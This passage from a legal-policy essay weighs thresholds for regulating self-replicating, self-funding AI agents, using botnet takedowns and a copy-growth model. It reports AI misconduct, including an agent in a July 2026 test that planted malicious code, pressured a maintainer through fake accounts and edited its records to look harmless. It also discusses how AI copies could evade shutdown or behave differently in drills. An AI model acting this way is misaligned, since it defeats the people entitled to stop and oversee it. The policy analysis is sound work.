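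JURIST describes a harder case, in which someone tells an agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent hires one worker to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked at a house overnight. None of the workers has reason to suspect stalking, so neither knowledge nor wilful blindness applies.

The person who gave that instruction can still be guilty under the rule on innocent agents. But the rule requires a guilty person at the start of the chain, and a sponsor who told the agent only to make money may have lacked the necessary intent. The same problem arises when agents hack. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could carry out physical crimes by hiring people, while the chain of delegation spreads responsibility among everyone involved.

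### A duty to name the client

Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to be required to disclose whether a client is an agent. Existing law partly covers this. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about what it is to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Neither law requires the agent to reveal whom it acts for.

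The AI label alone would do little. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, and workers on a site called RentAHuman presumably expect some clients to be software. The label would have helped the TaskRabbit worker, who asked directly and was lied to. That lie is also a reason to make the platform, rather than the agent, responsible for labelling. RentAHuman assigns different account codes to software connections and web users, so it could have labelled the 99 listings automatically, but it would have missed any agent that used the web pages.

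Naming the agent's principal would be more useful. JURIST points out that a worker who doesn't get paid can't tell whether the contract is with the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform. If the principal were named, the worker would know whom to sue, and workers and police would know whom to warn. A principal who lets an agent continue after a warning can no longer claim ignorance.

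The platform would have to check the client's identity. At present, a client's display name does not verify who they are, yet YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of the tasks required the worker to provide proof of identity. Some clients have good reasons for privacy, such as a person who wants someone to collect belongings from a violent partner's house. The platform could keep such a client's name on file and release it only to a court, provided that it also guaranteed the worker's pay. These measures would not affect agents that recruit through private messages. According to Artificial Studio, *Die Zeit* found that three people whom an agent had supposedly hired through RentAHuman had in fact dealt with it on X.

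An agent could also hire its principal. Under the earlier draft rule, somebody must accept responsibility for each agent every 90 days. The median price on RentAHuman in February was $25 per worker, so four or five renewals a year would cost $100 to $125, a little over 1% of the $24-a-day agent's annual costs. The price should be much higher if the person who signs must pay for any damage the agent causes and understands this. A platform could refuse to list such jobs, and the law could require anyone accepting responsibility to show that they can shut the agent down.

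## What botnet takedowns show about stopping copies

A person who accepts responsibility for an agent can promise to shut it down, but can do little to keep that promise once copies are running on machines they don't control. Police and technology companies have dealt with a similar problem for about two decades in botnets, which are networks of computers ("bots") that criminals have infected with the same hidden program and control remotely. Criminals use botnets to steal banking passwords, spread other malicious programs, or send a website so much traffic that it fails.

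### Central and peer-to-peer control

In a centrally controlled botnet, every bot regularly checks a command server for orders, usually through a web address written into the program. The bots do little without orders, so anyone who takes over the server or the address can disable the whole network, however large it is.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of some other bots, and any bot can pass on instructions. GameOver Zeus, which infected 500,000 to a million computers according to the law firm Hunton, worked this way. Virus Bulletin's *Game over for GameOver Zeus botnet?* (2014) explains that this design hides the botnet's infrastructure and makes a takedown much harder. Cleaning 1,000 bots out of a million leaves 999,000 that can still reach one another.

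| Botnet and takedown | Control | Infected machines | Arrests | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Peer-to-peer | 500,000 to 1 million | None; the alleged leader stayed in Russia | A small new version within weeks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Central, in layers | 1.6 million over about nine months | Two in Ukraine | The botnet itself, that November |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Central, in layers | 700,000 | None | A few new versions that December |
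| Kimwolf, March 2026 | Central, with servers that are easy to replace | Over 2 million | The alleged operator, two months later | Smaller fragments and imitators |

### What the police seized and what returned

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer botnet, suffered the most lasting defeat of the four. The operation against it began on 30 May 2014 under a temporary restraining order, according to *GameOver* (2014) by CrowdStrike, a security company whose analysts helped with the takedown. Investigators joined the network posing as ordinary bots and gave the real ones false lists of addresses that all led to a server the investigators ran. They also took over the backup web addresses that the bots would try next. In July, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. The criminals soon released a version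 without the peer-to-peer system, but its network stayed small.

Emotet's bots automatically installed updates from its command servers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of those servers and replaced the update with their own file, which cut the bots off from the criminals and deleted Emotet in April. Police had removed nearly every copy, but Emotet was back ten months after the takedown because a few people still had the source code and another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing Emotet on computers it already controlled. By March 2022, Emotet had about 130,000 bots.

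The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023, redirecting the bots to its own servers and telling them to uninstall the program. It also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The group kept attacking companies by other means, and new versions of Qakbot appeared in December. When US prosecutors charged the alleged leader in 2025, they said the group had taken to flooding employees with spam and then posing as the company's technical support to offer help, a method that doesn't require a botnet.

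Kimwolf's operators had the most practice at recovering. The botnet grew out of an older one, Aisuru, in 2025. That October the network company Lumen began blocking traffic to and from Kimwolf's command servers, and the operators restored service within hours (Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*). Lumen blocked more than 550 servers over four months. After Kimwolf lost its web addresses twice in December, its developers wrote a version that looks up its command server in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, with a backup on the anonymity network Tor (Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7*). No company keeps the blockchain record, so a court can't order one to delete it.

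On 19 March 2026, US agents seized web addresses and virtual servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The same day, police in Canada and Germany acted against the botnets' operators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

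A security fix may have damaged the Kimwolf botnet more than the seizures did. Kimwolf reached TV boxes inside people's homes through a weakness in residential proxy services, which rent out household internet connections. In January 2026 the security startup Synthient published the weakness, and dozens of proxy companies fixed it. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (November 2026) reports that the botnet has since split into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators can handle far more easily.

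The March seizure didn't end the Kimwolf botnet, but it can't have prompted the redesign described in CyberScoop's August article, *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team that analysed the rebuilt version, first found it on 3 February, before the seizure.

The devices Kimwolf had used remained available to other criminals. Several botnets copied its way of spreading and competed for the same devices. In November, The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash via Legitimate* (2026) put one newer network at more than 100,000 active devices a day. Kimwolf had itself benefited from an earlier police takedown. In CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*, a Lumen engineer says the August 2025 seizure of the Rapper Bot botnet cleared the way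 for Aisuru and Kimwolf to reach full strength.

Arrests and frozen money contributed less to the takedowns than one might expect. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man as Kimwolf's alleged operator, and investigators say they traced him partly through account and transaction records, the kind of records that identity checks produce (Krebs on Security (2026)). But the bots run at their victims' expense and don't need their operator's money. Seizing $8.6 million from Qakbot's operators punished them and could help compensate victims, but it was the uninstall command that removed the bots.

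### The race between copying and removal

Qu and colleagues describe the race between copying and takedown with one condition. A lineage, meaning an agent and all its descendants, persists when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The Greek letter lambda stands for a rate. The left side is the number of working new copies that each copy produces per day, and the right side is the share of copies that somebody removes per day. If both rates stay constant, a population that starts with N₀ copies has this many after t days:

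N₀ × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

Suppose each copy makes 0.5 new copies a day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.3 per copy per day. The population then grows at a rate of 0.2 a day and doubles about every 3.5 days, so a thousand copies become roughly 400,000 in a month. If defenders raise the removal rate to 0.6, the population shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a day and halves about every seven days, so a thousand copies fall to about 50 in a month.

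If the police destroy 90% of the copies in one day but the rates stay at 0.5 and 0.3, the population returns to its old size in less than 12 days. If they destroy 99%, it takes 23 days. A raid has a lasting effect only if it changes one of the rates or catches every copy. The Emotet takedown changed a rate for a while, because the botnet couldn't install new copies without its servers. Synthient's disclosure also slowed copying, by closing the way in.

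The cleanup of GameOver Zeus shows how slowly people remove a program from their own machines. By the July 2014 report to the court, about six weeks after the operation began, internet providers and victims had reduced the number of infected computers by 31%, a removal rate of about 0.009 a day. The AI replicators that Anthropic expects on household devices would double every few days. If they doubled every three days, defenders would need a removal rate of 0.23 a day to stop the growth, about 26 times the rate achieved against GameOver Zeus.

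The slow cleanup did little harm in 2014 because the bots had stopped receiving the criminals' orders. An AI that carries its own weights and instructions would keep copying itself during such a cleanup.

The number of copies matters most when it is very small, because luck can then end a lineage. If copying and removal happen at random at rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a lineage with one copy left has a 60% chance (0.3 divided by 0.5) of dying out before it can recover. With ten copies left, all ten lines have to die out, so the chance is 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power). A lawmaker therefore couldn't use a limit of 1,000 copies to predict which lineages will survive, because lineages would reach it far too late.

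In practice, copying slows as vulnerable machines run out, and removal slows once only the best-hidden copies remain. Both rates are also hard to measure from outside, since defenders see only the copies they find. The condition is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting the number of copies.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control by governments and cloud companies would affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. The botnet cases partly support this, since Emotet returned and Kimwolf survives in fragments. But a fragmented botnet does less damage than one with two million devices, so making such agents less common would be well worthwhile.

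### What carries over to AI copies

An AI copy with its own weights is easier to notice than an ordinary bot. A three-megabyte bot program takes about a second to send over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. The 52-gigabyte model from Anthropic's TV-box experiment would take nearly six hours, long enough for an internet provider to notice. Agents can avoid these transfers by downloading the weights from a public library, as some of Palisade's did, but the library's operator could then block the downloads, at least until the agents found another site with the same file.

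Running the model also takes far more computing power than a bot uses while waiting for orders. A company can check its GPUs for this extra load, as it could with the adaptive worm, but the owner of a household device may notice only that films have started to stutter.

AI copies are harder to remove than bots because the best methods against botnets rely on the bots acting on what they are sent. Emotet and Qakbot deleted themselves because they followed any instruction from the right server. A self-contained agent has no such server, so the police would have to get into each machine separately. GameOver Zeus had no central server either, but its bots accepted one another's lists, and investigators exploited this. An AI lineage might have a similar weakness if its copies shared a wallet or exchanged notes, because anyone who could imitate a copy might feed the others false information. Copies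 that never communicate avoid this danger, but they can't pool money or warn one another.

The biggest difference is that people did the adapting in all four botnets. They replaced blocked servers, moved the address book to a blockchain and found new ways to reach victims. Arresting those people, or wearing them out, slows this work. If each AI copy could adapt on its own, arrests would not slow it, and defenders might face several new versions at once. The kind of repair that broke up Kimwolf would also be less effective against an adaptive agent, because the agent could look for another weakness after the proxy companies fixed theirs.

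Current botnets that use AI may still depend on a central control channel, as older ones did. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet built around an AI agent that breaks into poorly configured servers and spreads to others within reach. Its operators control it through the messaging app Telegram. If the agent waits for their orders, cutting off their Telegram accounts could disrupt the botnet much as seizing a command server would. If a future version acted without orders, the operators would lose control of it, but the copies would keep running.

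An agent that rents its model or its servers is easier to stop than either kind of botnet, because a provider can close its account in minutes. Stopping it gets harder as the number of providers that could each keep it alive grows. One company can shut down five copies on a single cloud account, but if the copies are spread across five companies in five countries, all five companies have to act, and the lineage can try to recover until the slowest one does.

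### Court orders and borders

Taking over a stranger's computer is normally a crime, even to clean it, so each takedown needed legal authority. In the GameOver Zeus case, the US government used a civil procedure that lets it ask a court to stop an ongoing fraud before anyone is convicted. The judge's order covered the infected computers and any servers communicating with them, according to CRN's *Zeus Gameover Botnet Disrupted In Crackdown Tied To CryptoLocker*. For Kimwolf, agents had seizure warrants for web addresses registered in the US and for virtual servers.

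Most warrants from a US judge used to apply only within the judge's own district. Since December 2016, a federal rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country if those computers are in five or more districts. Like the felony threshold of ten damaged computers, this rule depends on a count of victims.

American warrants do not cover servers abroad, such as one in Frankfurt. In the Emotet case, foreign police replaced files on servers in their own countries, and infected computers in the US then downloaded the replacements as a routine update. This let the FBI's partners clean American machines without the FBI sending anything to those machines. The case left open whether police may alter computers abroad whose owners and governments never agreed to it.

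The US, Canada and Germany have joined the Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests. Russia hasn't joined. Unit 42 traced 22 machines in Kimwolf's command network to Saint Petersburg, and the alleged leaders of GameOver Zeus and Qakbot lived in Russia, where American warrants have no force.

Formal requests for legal help between countries can take months. At a growth rate of 0.2 a day, a single copy left running abroad would become about 400 copies, on average, in 30 days. Police would therefore need to prepare their requests in advance and act in every country at once, as they did against the botnets. But those investigations took months, and the botnets kept growing in the meantime.

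Companies can sometimes act faster than police. Lumen needed no court order to block Kimwolf's traffic on its own network. In November, Google cut ties with a Chinese manufacturer whose TV boxes had preinstalled malware, and used legal action to take down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. Krebs on Security reports that this freed more than 1.3 million boxes from one botnet. Unlike police, manufacturers can also fix devices before anyone buys them.

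Like hacking law, these powers don't cover a lineage that rents every server honestly, because the civil procedure requires fraud or a similar offence and the warrants require evidence of a crime. A court might declare the money ownerless or order a particular host to close an account, but it would have no obvious power to order the removal of every copy.

### Resilience as a threshold

A law could fill that gap by asking how hard an agent is to stop. Income and copies both affect the answer, since money pays for new servers and extra copies make extinction by bad luck less likely, but neither settles it. Kimwolf's bots earned nothing for themselves, and GameOver Zeus lost control of nearly all its bots within weeks despite having hundreds of thousands of them. What mattered was how quickly the operators could replace what they lost, and whether anyone could interrupt that. Resilience in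 this sense may be a better basis for a threshold than either income or the number of copies. It might read:

> An AI agent crosses the line if any copy of it is still acting seven days after someone with the legal right to stop the agent orders it to stop.

The phrase about a legal right is necessary because resilience is usually desirable. A hospital's records system should survive a fire, and a popular website should keep running when a data centre loses power, but their owners can still turn them off. The threshold would cover only systems that keep running against the wishes of the people entitled to shut them down.

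"Any copy" is a strict standard, but one surviving copy can restore the population. If a shutdown catches 999 copies out of 1,000 and the last one grows at a rate of 0.2 a day, the population will on average be back to 1,000 in about five weeks. The researchers who built the adaptive worm missed one copy on their own test network, so even a well-equipped operator could fail this test by accident. A law might give operators more time before any penalty if they report the failure immediately.

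The flaw in this threshold is that it takes effect only after a shutdown has failed. Lawmakers could get earlier evidence by requiring a shutdown drill, before release and once a year afterwards, for any agent that can rent servers or install itself on new machines. The operator would start copies on an isolated network and order them to stop, and an outside inspector would then search for any still running. To test more than obedience, the inspector could also close one account or server without warning and measure how quickly the agent replaces it.

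An agent might behave well in a drill and differently elsewhere, especially if it recognises the test, and criminals would skip the drill. Stopping criminals would depend on quicker court orders and on companies fixing weak devices. The drill would mainly affect legitimate developers, who could find out whether they can stop their own agent while all its copies are still on a network they control.

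## The thresholds tested on all the cases

Some programs earn far more than they cost and have done little harm, and several of the most harmful agents so far needed no income because a sponsor paid for everything. These cases count against a legal threshold based on self-funding, which rests on the assumption that an agent becomes more dangerous once it can pay its own way.

### Truth Terminal and trading programs

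Truth Terminal, the chatbot to which Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin, posts on X about a joke religion. In October 2024 an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT in the religion's honour, and users sent some to the bot's wallet. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that the bot held about 1.93 million tokens, worth about $1 million on paper when the price reached 52 cents. That sum would pay to run the $24-a-day agent for more than a century.

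Other tokens added to the bot's wealth. In January 2025 its creator, Andy Ayrey, arranged a private sale of 15 million of the bot's Fartcoin tokens, worth about $22 million at the market price. CryptoRank reports that the wallet still held over $7.4 million in Fartcoin afterwards. The buyer had to keep the tokens long term to avoid a crash, which suggests that the bot couldn't have sold its whole holding at the quoted price.

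Truth Terminal doesn't control this money. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) points out that Ayrey owns the bot, edits its code, can shut it down at any time and has the legal duties of an owner. Ayrey also chooses among its possible outputs, as he explains in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. The draft self-funding statute applies only to agents that can spend without a person's approval, so it would exclude Truth Terminal.

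The forum post *Truth Terminal* treats the episode as a warning that AI can manipulate markets. The bot's endorsement probably helped GOAT's price, but neither the bot nor Ayrey created the token. The known harm is modest. Someone who bought GOAT at its peak of 85 cents had lost about 18% by 25 October, when it traded at around 70 cents.

Automated trading programs are a clearer counterexample because they earn cash. Virtu Financial, an American trading firm, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. In 2013 it made a net profit of $182 million on revenue of $665 million. Nobody approves each trade, so the draft statute might well cover Virtu's programs if they count as AI. But the firm owns the money, trades in its own name and can switch the programs off.

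These programs do some harm. Economists led by Matteo Aquilina estimated that races between fast traders cost other investors about $5 billion a year worldwide, or less than half a cent per $100 of shares traded. In 2012 a faulty program at another firm, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, but the loss fell mainly on Knight. Lazar expects AI agents to cause new kinds of sudden market crash, so the harm may grow.

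### Agents that needed no income

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic has high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the attacks. The group used Claude for 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

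The sponsor of the agent in AISI's July 2026 test had no harmful purpose. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access allowed and the filters that developers use to prevent misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

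The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The agent needed no money because AISI supplied the computing power.

It is less clear how often agents would do this elsewhere. After four earlier incidents, Anthropic searched its own test records, had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other incidents as severe. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found similar problems in other companies' models. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

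An agent could also take computing power from the company that built it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to remove. This was a judgment about what could happen. The companies could also withdraw from the study silently or remove confidential details. METR expected such deployments to become much harder to remove within months, so its finding may already be out of date.

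80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that an agent's most likely motive would be to get more computing power to finish a task. A tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic estimated that the company would catch a misbehaving agent within days or, at most, weeks. In a separate test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in four attempts. A model of about that generation could therefore plausibly take computing power without permission long before it could earn enough to buy any.

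### Five tests on nineteen cases

The table below compares five possible legal tests:

- **Copy count:** more than 1,000 copies run, or the system starts copies of itself without a person approving each one.
- **Net self-funding:** payments from outsiders cover the market price of everything the agent uses over 90 days.
- **Adaptation:** the agent changes its strategy, tools or code when something fails.
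- **Unlawful acquisition:** the agent obtains resources in a way that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately.
- **Combined test:** the agent obtains its own resources, adapts, and no identified person can stop it.

In the last condition of the combined test, an "identified person" is a person or company that has accepted responsibility for the agent and can stop every copy. A host that doesn't know what its server is running doesn't qualify. Nous Research, an AI company that has experimented with giving agents their own accounts, divides control of an agent into its memory, the program that runs it, its accounts and its model. Whoever controls the program, the accounts or the model can usually stop the agent.

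A law should cover a case if an agent or person harmed others or tried to, took resources without permission, or left an agent running with nobody responsible for it. The table treats laboratory agents as if someone had released them. It omits METR's 2023 agents, AISI's benchmark, the Fudan copying experiments and the TaskRabbit test because those studies measured abilities under the researchers' direction. "False alarm" means a test covers a case it should not cover, "miss" means it fails to cover a case it should, and a question mark means the answer is disputed.

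| Case | Should a law cover it? | Copy count | Net self-funding | Adaptation | Unlawful acquisition | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email service with 100,000 copies | No | False alarm | False alarm | Right | Right | Right |
| Coding agents that start helpers or retrain their model | No | False alarm | Right | False alarm | Right | Right |
| Profitable shop agent with a known owner | No | Right | False alarm | False alarm | Right | Right? |
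| Andon Labs' shops and the OpenLife agents | No | Right | Right | False alarm | Right | Right |
| Fortune Cat, the agent with 371 children | No | False alarm | Right | False alarm | Right | Right |
| EternalSeedBox with paying users | No | False alarm | False alarm | Right | Right | Right |
| Original Spore.fun agent | No | False alarm | False alarm? | Right | Right | Right |
| Truth Terminal | No | Right | False alarm? | Right | Right? | Right |
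| Automated trading programs | No | Right | False alarm | False alarm? | Right | Right |
| Lone agent with an absent sponsor | Yes | Miss | Right | Right? | Miss | Right? |
| Agents spreading on stolen office computers or TV boxes, and the adaptive worm | Yes | Right | Miss? | Right | Right | Right |
| Palisade's chain of copies | Yes | Right? | Miss? | Right | Right | Right |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Yes | Miss | Miss | Right | Right | Miss |
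| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Yes | Miss | Miss | Right | Right | Miss |
| AISI's July 2026 test | Yes | Miss | Miss | Right | Right? | Miss |
| Small unauthorised deployment inside an AI company | Yes | Right? | Miss? | Right? | Miss? | Miss |
| ROME's cryptocurrency mining | Yes | Miss | Miss? | Miss? | Miss? | Miss |
| Charles Parks's cryptojacking | Yes | Miss | Miss? | Miss | Right | Miss |
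| Kimwolf and the other botnets | Yes | Right | Miss? | Miss | Right | Miss |

Net self-funding does worst, with six false alarms and nine misses. Copy count has five false alarms and six misses, and adaptation has five false alarms and three misses. Unlawful acquisition and the combined test have no false alarms, but unlawful acquisition has three misses and the combined test has seven.

These totals depend on the choice of cases, which leans heavily towards notorious incidents. A test that covers coding agents by mistake gets only one false alarm in that row, but it would cause far more trouble in practice because ordinary coding agents vastly outnumber worms.

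### The disputed cells

Six of the self-funding test's nine misses would disappear if the law counted computing power taken without permission as free, as the draft statute does. But the test would then work mainly by detecting theft, which the unlawful acquisition test does directly.

The dispute over Truth Terminal and the original Spore.fun agent is about what counts as income. Both became rich mainly through gifts or rising token prices, which a strict definition of income would exclude. Truth Terminal's gains would also be unlawful if its promotion of GOAT was market manipulation. Trading programs count as adaptive only if adjusting to the market within rules that people wrote counts as a change of strategy.

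In Palisade's experiment, Claude installed a different company's model, so it arguably didn't copy itself. An agent inside an AI company might likewise install whatever model it could reach. METR's study also leaves open how well such an agent would adapt.

ROME and the unauthorised deployment are harder to judge by the unlawful acquisition test because both involve computers the agent already had permission to use, so the conduct may be misuse without being a crime. ROME's developers don't describe it changing its approach after a failure, so the evidence for adaptation is weak. In AISI's test, the agent's fake accounts broke GitHub's rules, which isn't necessarily criminal, but trying to plant malicious code probably would be if a person did it.

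The lone agent meets the combined test only if it adapts. If it can do just one kind of job, it will run out of money when demand for that job ends, so excluding it does less harm. The profitable shop's owner can stop the agent but may no longer be monitoring it. The combined test clears the shop as long as the owner is formally responsible, so the test also needs the earlier 90-day renewal rule.

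### The combined test's seven misses

In every case that the combined test misses, a person or company could still stop the agent or program, or people were doing the adapting. Whether these misses are failures depends on the purpose of the law. Parks, the botnet operators and the group behind the espionage campaign all acted deliberately, so existing criminal law already covers them. An AI offence would do little to help the police find them.

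The other four misses involve companies or researchers who didn't intend the agent's conduct. OpenAI could stop its models and AISI could stop its test, but neither had adequate monitoring when the trouble began. The remedy for this should be a duty to contain and monitor agents rather than a threshold for runaway agents, because the duty would apply before anyone had to ask whether the agent was out of control.

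A law that used both the unlawful acquisition test and the combined test would clearly cover six of the ten dangerous cases, and probably a seventh, AISI's test. It would cover the lone agent only if that agent adapts, and it might miss ROME and the unauthorised deployment. It would exclude all nine harmless cases, unless Truth Terminal's promotion of GOAT was unlawful. The two tests work well together because the unlawful acquisition test covers harmful ways of getting resources, while the combined test covers an agent that gets them lawfully but has nobody in charge.

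### How each test meets the five requirements

| Test | Can someone observe it? | Is it early enough? | Is it hard to evade? | Does it exclude ordinary use? | Does it identify who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy count | Easily for a company's own copies, rarely for hidden ones | Yes, if it applies from the first copy | No | No | Usually only when a company runs the copies |
| Net self-funding | Only with good accounts | No, because it needs months of income | No | No | The operator, if there is one |
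| Adaptation | Yes, in a test before release | Yes | No, because better scaffolding can add it later | No | The developer who takes the test |
| Unlawful acquisition | Often only when a victim notices | No | Fairly | Yes | Not reliably when nobody intended the act |
| Combined test | With difficulty | Partly, with shutdown drills | Partly | Yes | No |

The combined test works well on ordinary use because its result depends on whether anyone is in charge. That condition also makes it a poor basis for a criminal offence, because if no identified person can stop an agent, there may be nobody to prosecute. A legislature could make it an offence for the last responsible person to abandon an agent without shutting it down, but the police would still have to find that person.

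The test would work better as the basis for a court order. A judge who found that an agent obtained its own resources, adapted and had nobody in charge could order hosts and wallet companies to cut it off, even if it had committed no crime. Courts have no obvious power to do this now. The order would no longer be needed if someone came forward and took control, so a mistaken order would do less harm than a wrongful conviction.

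Proving that nobody can stop an agent is difficult, because investigators can't question people they haven't found. A law could deal with this by requiring the host to notify every known contact. If nobody accepted responsibility and demonstrated control within, say, seven days, the judge could presume that nobody can stop the agent. An operator might still pay a stranger to respond, but the stranger would have to stop the agent in front of an inspector, which is much harder to fake than a signature.

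### The case for a resource test

A resource test can cover the lone agent before it harms anyone. The agent has made no copies and earns its money lawfully, so neither the copy count nor the unlawful acquisition test covers it. But an agent with a steady surplus can rent a second server when the first host closes its account, or pay a person to pass an identity check. A ban on copying would apply only after the agent had started using the money to spread.

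Money also leaves records that a model's abilities don't. A bank can see deposits and a hosting company can see rent payments without knowing how capable the model is or whether its weights have changed. If an agent pays from a public wallet, investigators can often follow the payments without the operator's help.

There is also an argument for setting reporting rules now, while few if any businesses depend on agents that support themselves without supervision. Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing from its $5,000, and the agents at OpenLife couldn't pay their bills. If lawmakers wait until self-supporting agents are common, a strict rule would disrupt far more lawful trade.

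These arguments concern what an agent can buy rather than whether it makes a profit, so they support a break-even test less strongly than the earlier rule about agents that hold enough money to cover a year's running costs.

### The case for keeping a ban on copying

Applying a ban on copying doesn't require examining an agent's finances. Investigators who find the same agent on two computers don't have to estimate the value of a free trial or decide whether a tip counts as income. The ban can also apply from the first unauthorised copy, when the agent is easiest to remove.

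METR's study gives another reason to keep the ban. The agents it assessed could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment but couldn't make it robust. 80,000 Hours lists creating backup copies among the things an agent would have to do to survive for weeks. A ban on unauthorised copying would therefore apply before a small deployment became persistent, even if the agent had never earned any money.

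Most of the false alarms come from banning too much. A narrower rule might read:

> No AI agent may install or start itself, or another agent to continue its work, on a computer or account that its operator has no right to use for that purpose.

This wording would not cover the email service, however many copies it runs. A programmer's helper agents are lawful because the programmer is allowed to use the computers they run on. Fortune Cat's 371 children would also be lawful if their creator had permission to run them on Conway Cloud. The wording would cover the adaptive worm and Palisade's agents, including those that installed a different model.

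The ban would still not cover the lone agent when it rents a second server honestly, or harm done by a single copy. But few legitimate products need an agent to install itself on other people's computers without permission, so the ban would barely affect ordinary users. It would add little to hacking law, though, which already covers most deliberate break-ins. It would be most useful where nobody intended the copying, provided the law made the operator responsible for preventing it.

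### Other uses for a self-funding test

If self-funding were an element of an offence, prosecutors would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Whether the $24-a-day agent qualified as self-funding could then depend on $15 of free credit or the choice of a 30-day or 90-day period. A defendant could admit to abandoning a dangerous agent and still be acquitted because the accounts showed a loss of $1 a day.

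The same accounts would be more useful as evidence. If an agent kept paying for its server for six months after its sponsor last logged in, that would support a finding that nobody was supervising it. The court wouldn't need to know the agent's exact profit. Other evidence could outweigh the financial records. For example, Truth Terminal's wallet held millions of dollars, but proof that Ayrey controlled the bot would answer the concern that nobody could stop it.

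We can accept more false alarms from a reporting trigger than from a criminal offence, because a mistake leads to paperwork rather than prison. The rules for automated trading are a useful precedent. In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. The law doesn't treat their profits as suspicious. A similar rule for AI agents could require a report, and a named person who can stop the agent, when an agent can spend more than a set amount without approval.

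The amount would have to be high enough to exempt the hobbyist whose agent received a $5 tip. If it were set at $8,760, the cost of running the $24-a-day agent for a year, the rule would cover the original Spore.fun agent but not Fortune Cat with its $7.61. A regulator would have to review the amount as running costs fell. An agent on stolen TV boxes would never report anything, so the trigger can't replace a ban on taking computing power.

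Self-funding could also increase the penalty for another crime. If someone deliberately uses an agent to steal $50,000 and spends it on a car, the victims lose $50,000. If the agent instead keeps the money to pay for its own servers at $24 a day, the victims lose the same amount, but the agent can also keep running for more than five and a half years. A judge could give a longer sentence for that persistence, much as US hacking law treats damage to ten or more computers as more serious.

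For the higher penalty, prosecutors should have to prove only that the defendant knew the proceeds would keep the agent running, not that the agent's income exceeded its costs. A thief who gave an agent enough stolen money to run for a year would deserve the higher penalty even if the agent never earned anything. The rule would do nothing about an agent whose sponsor can't be found, because a court can't lengthen the sentence of someone it hasn't convicted.
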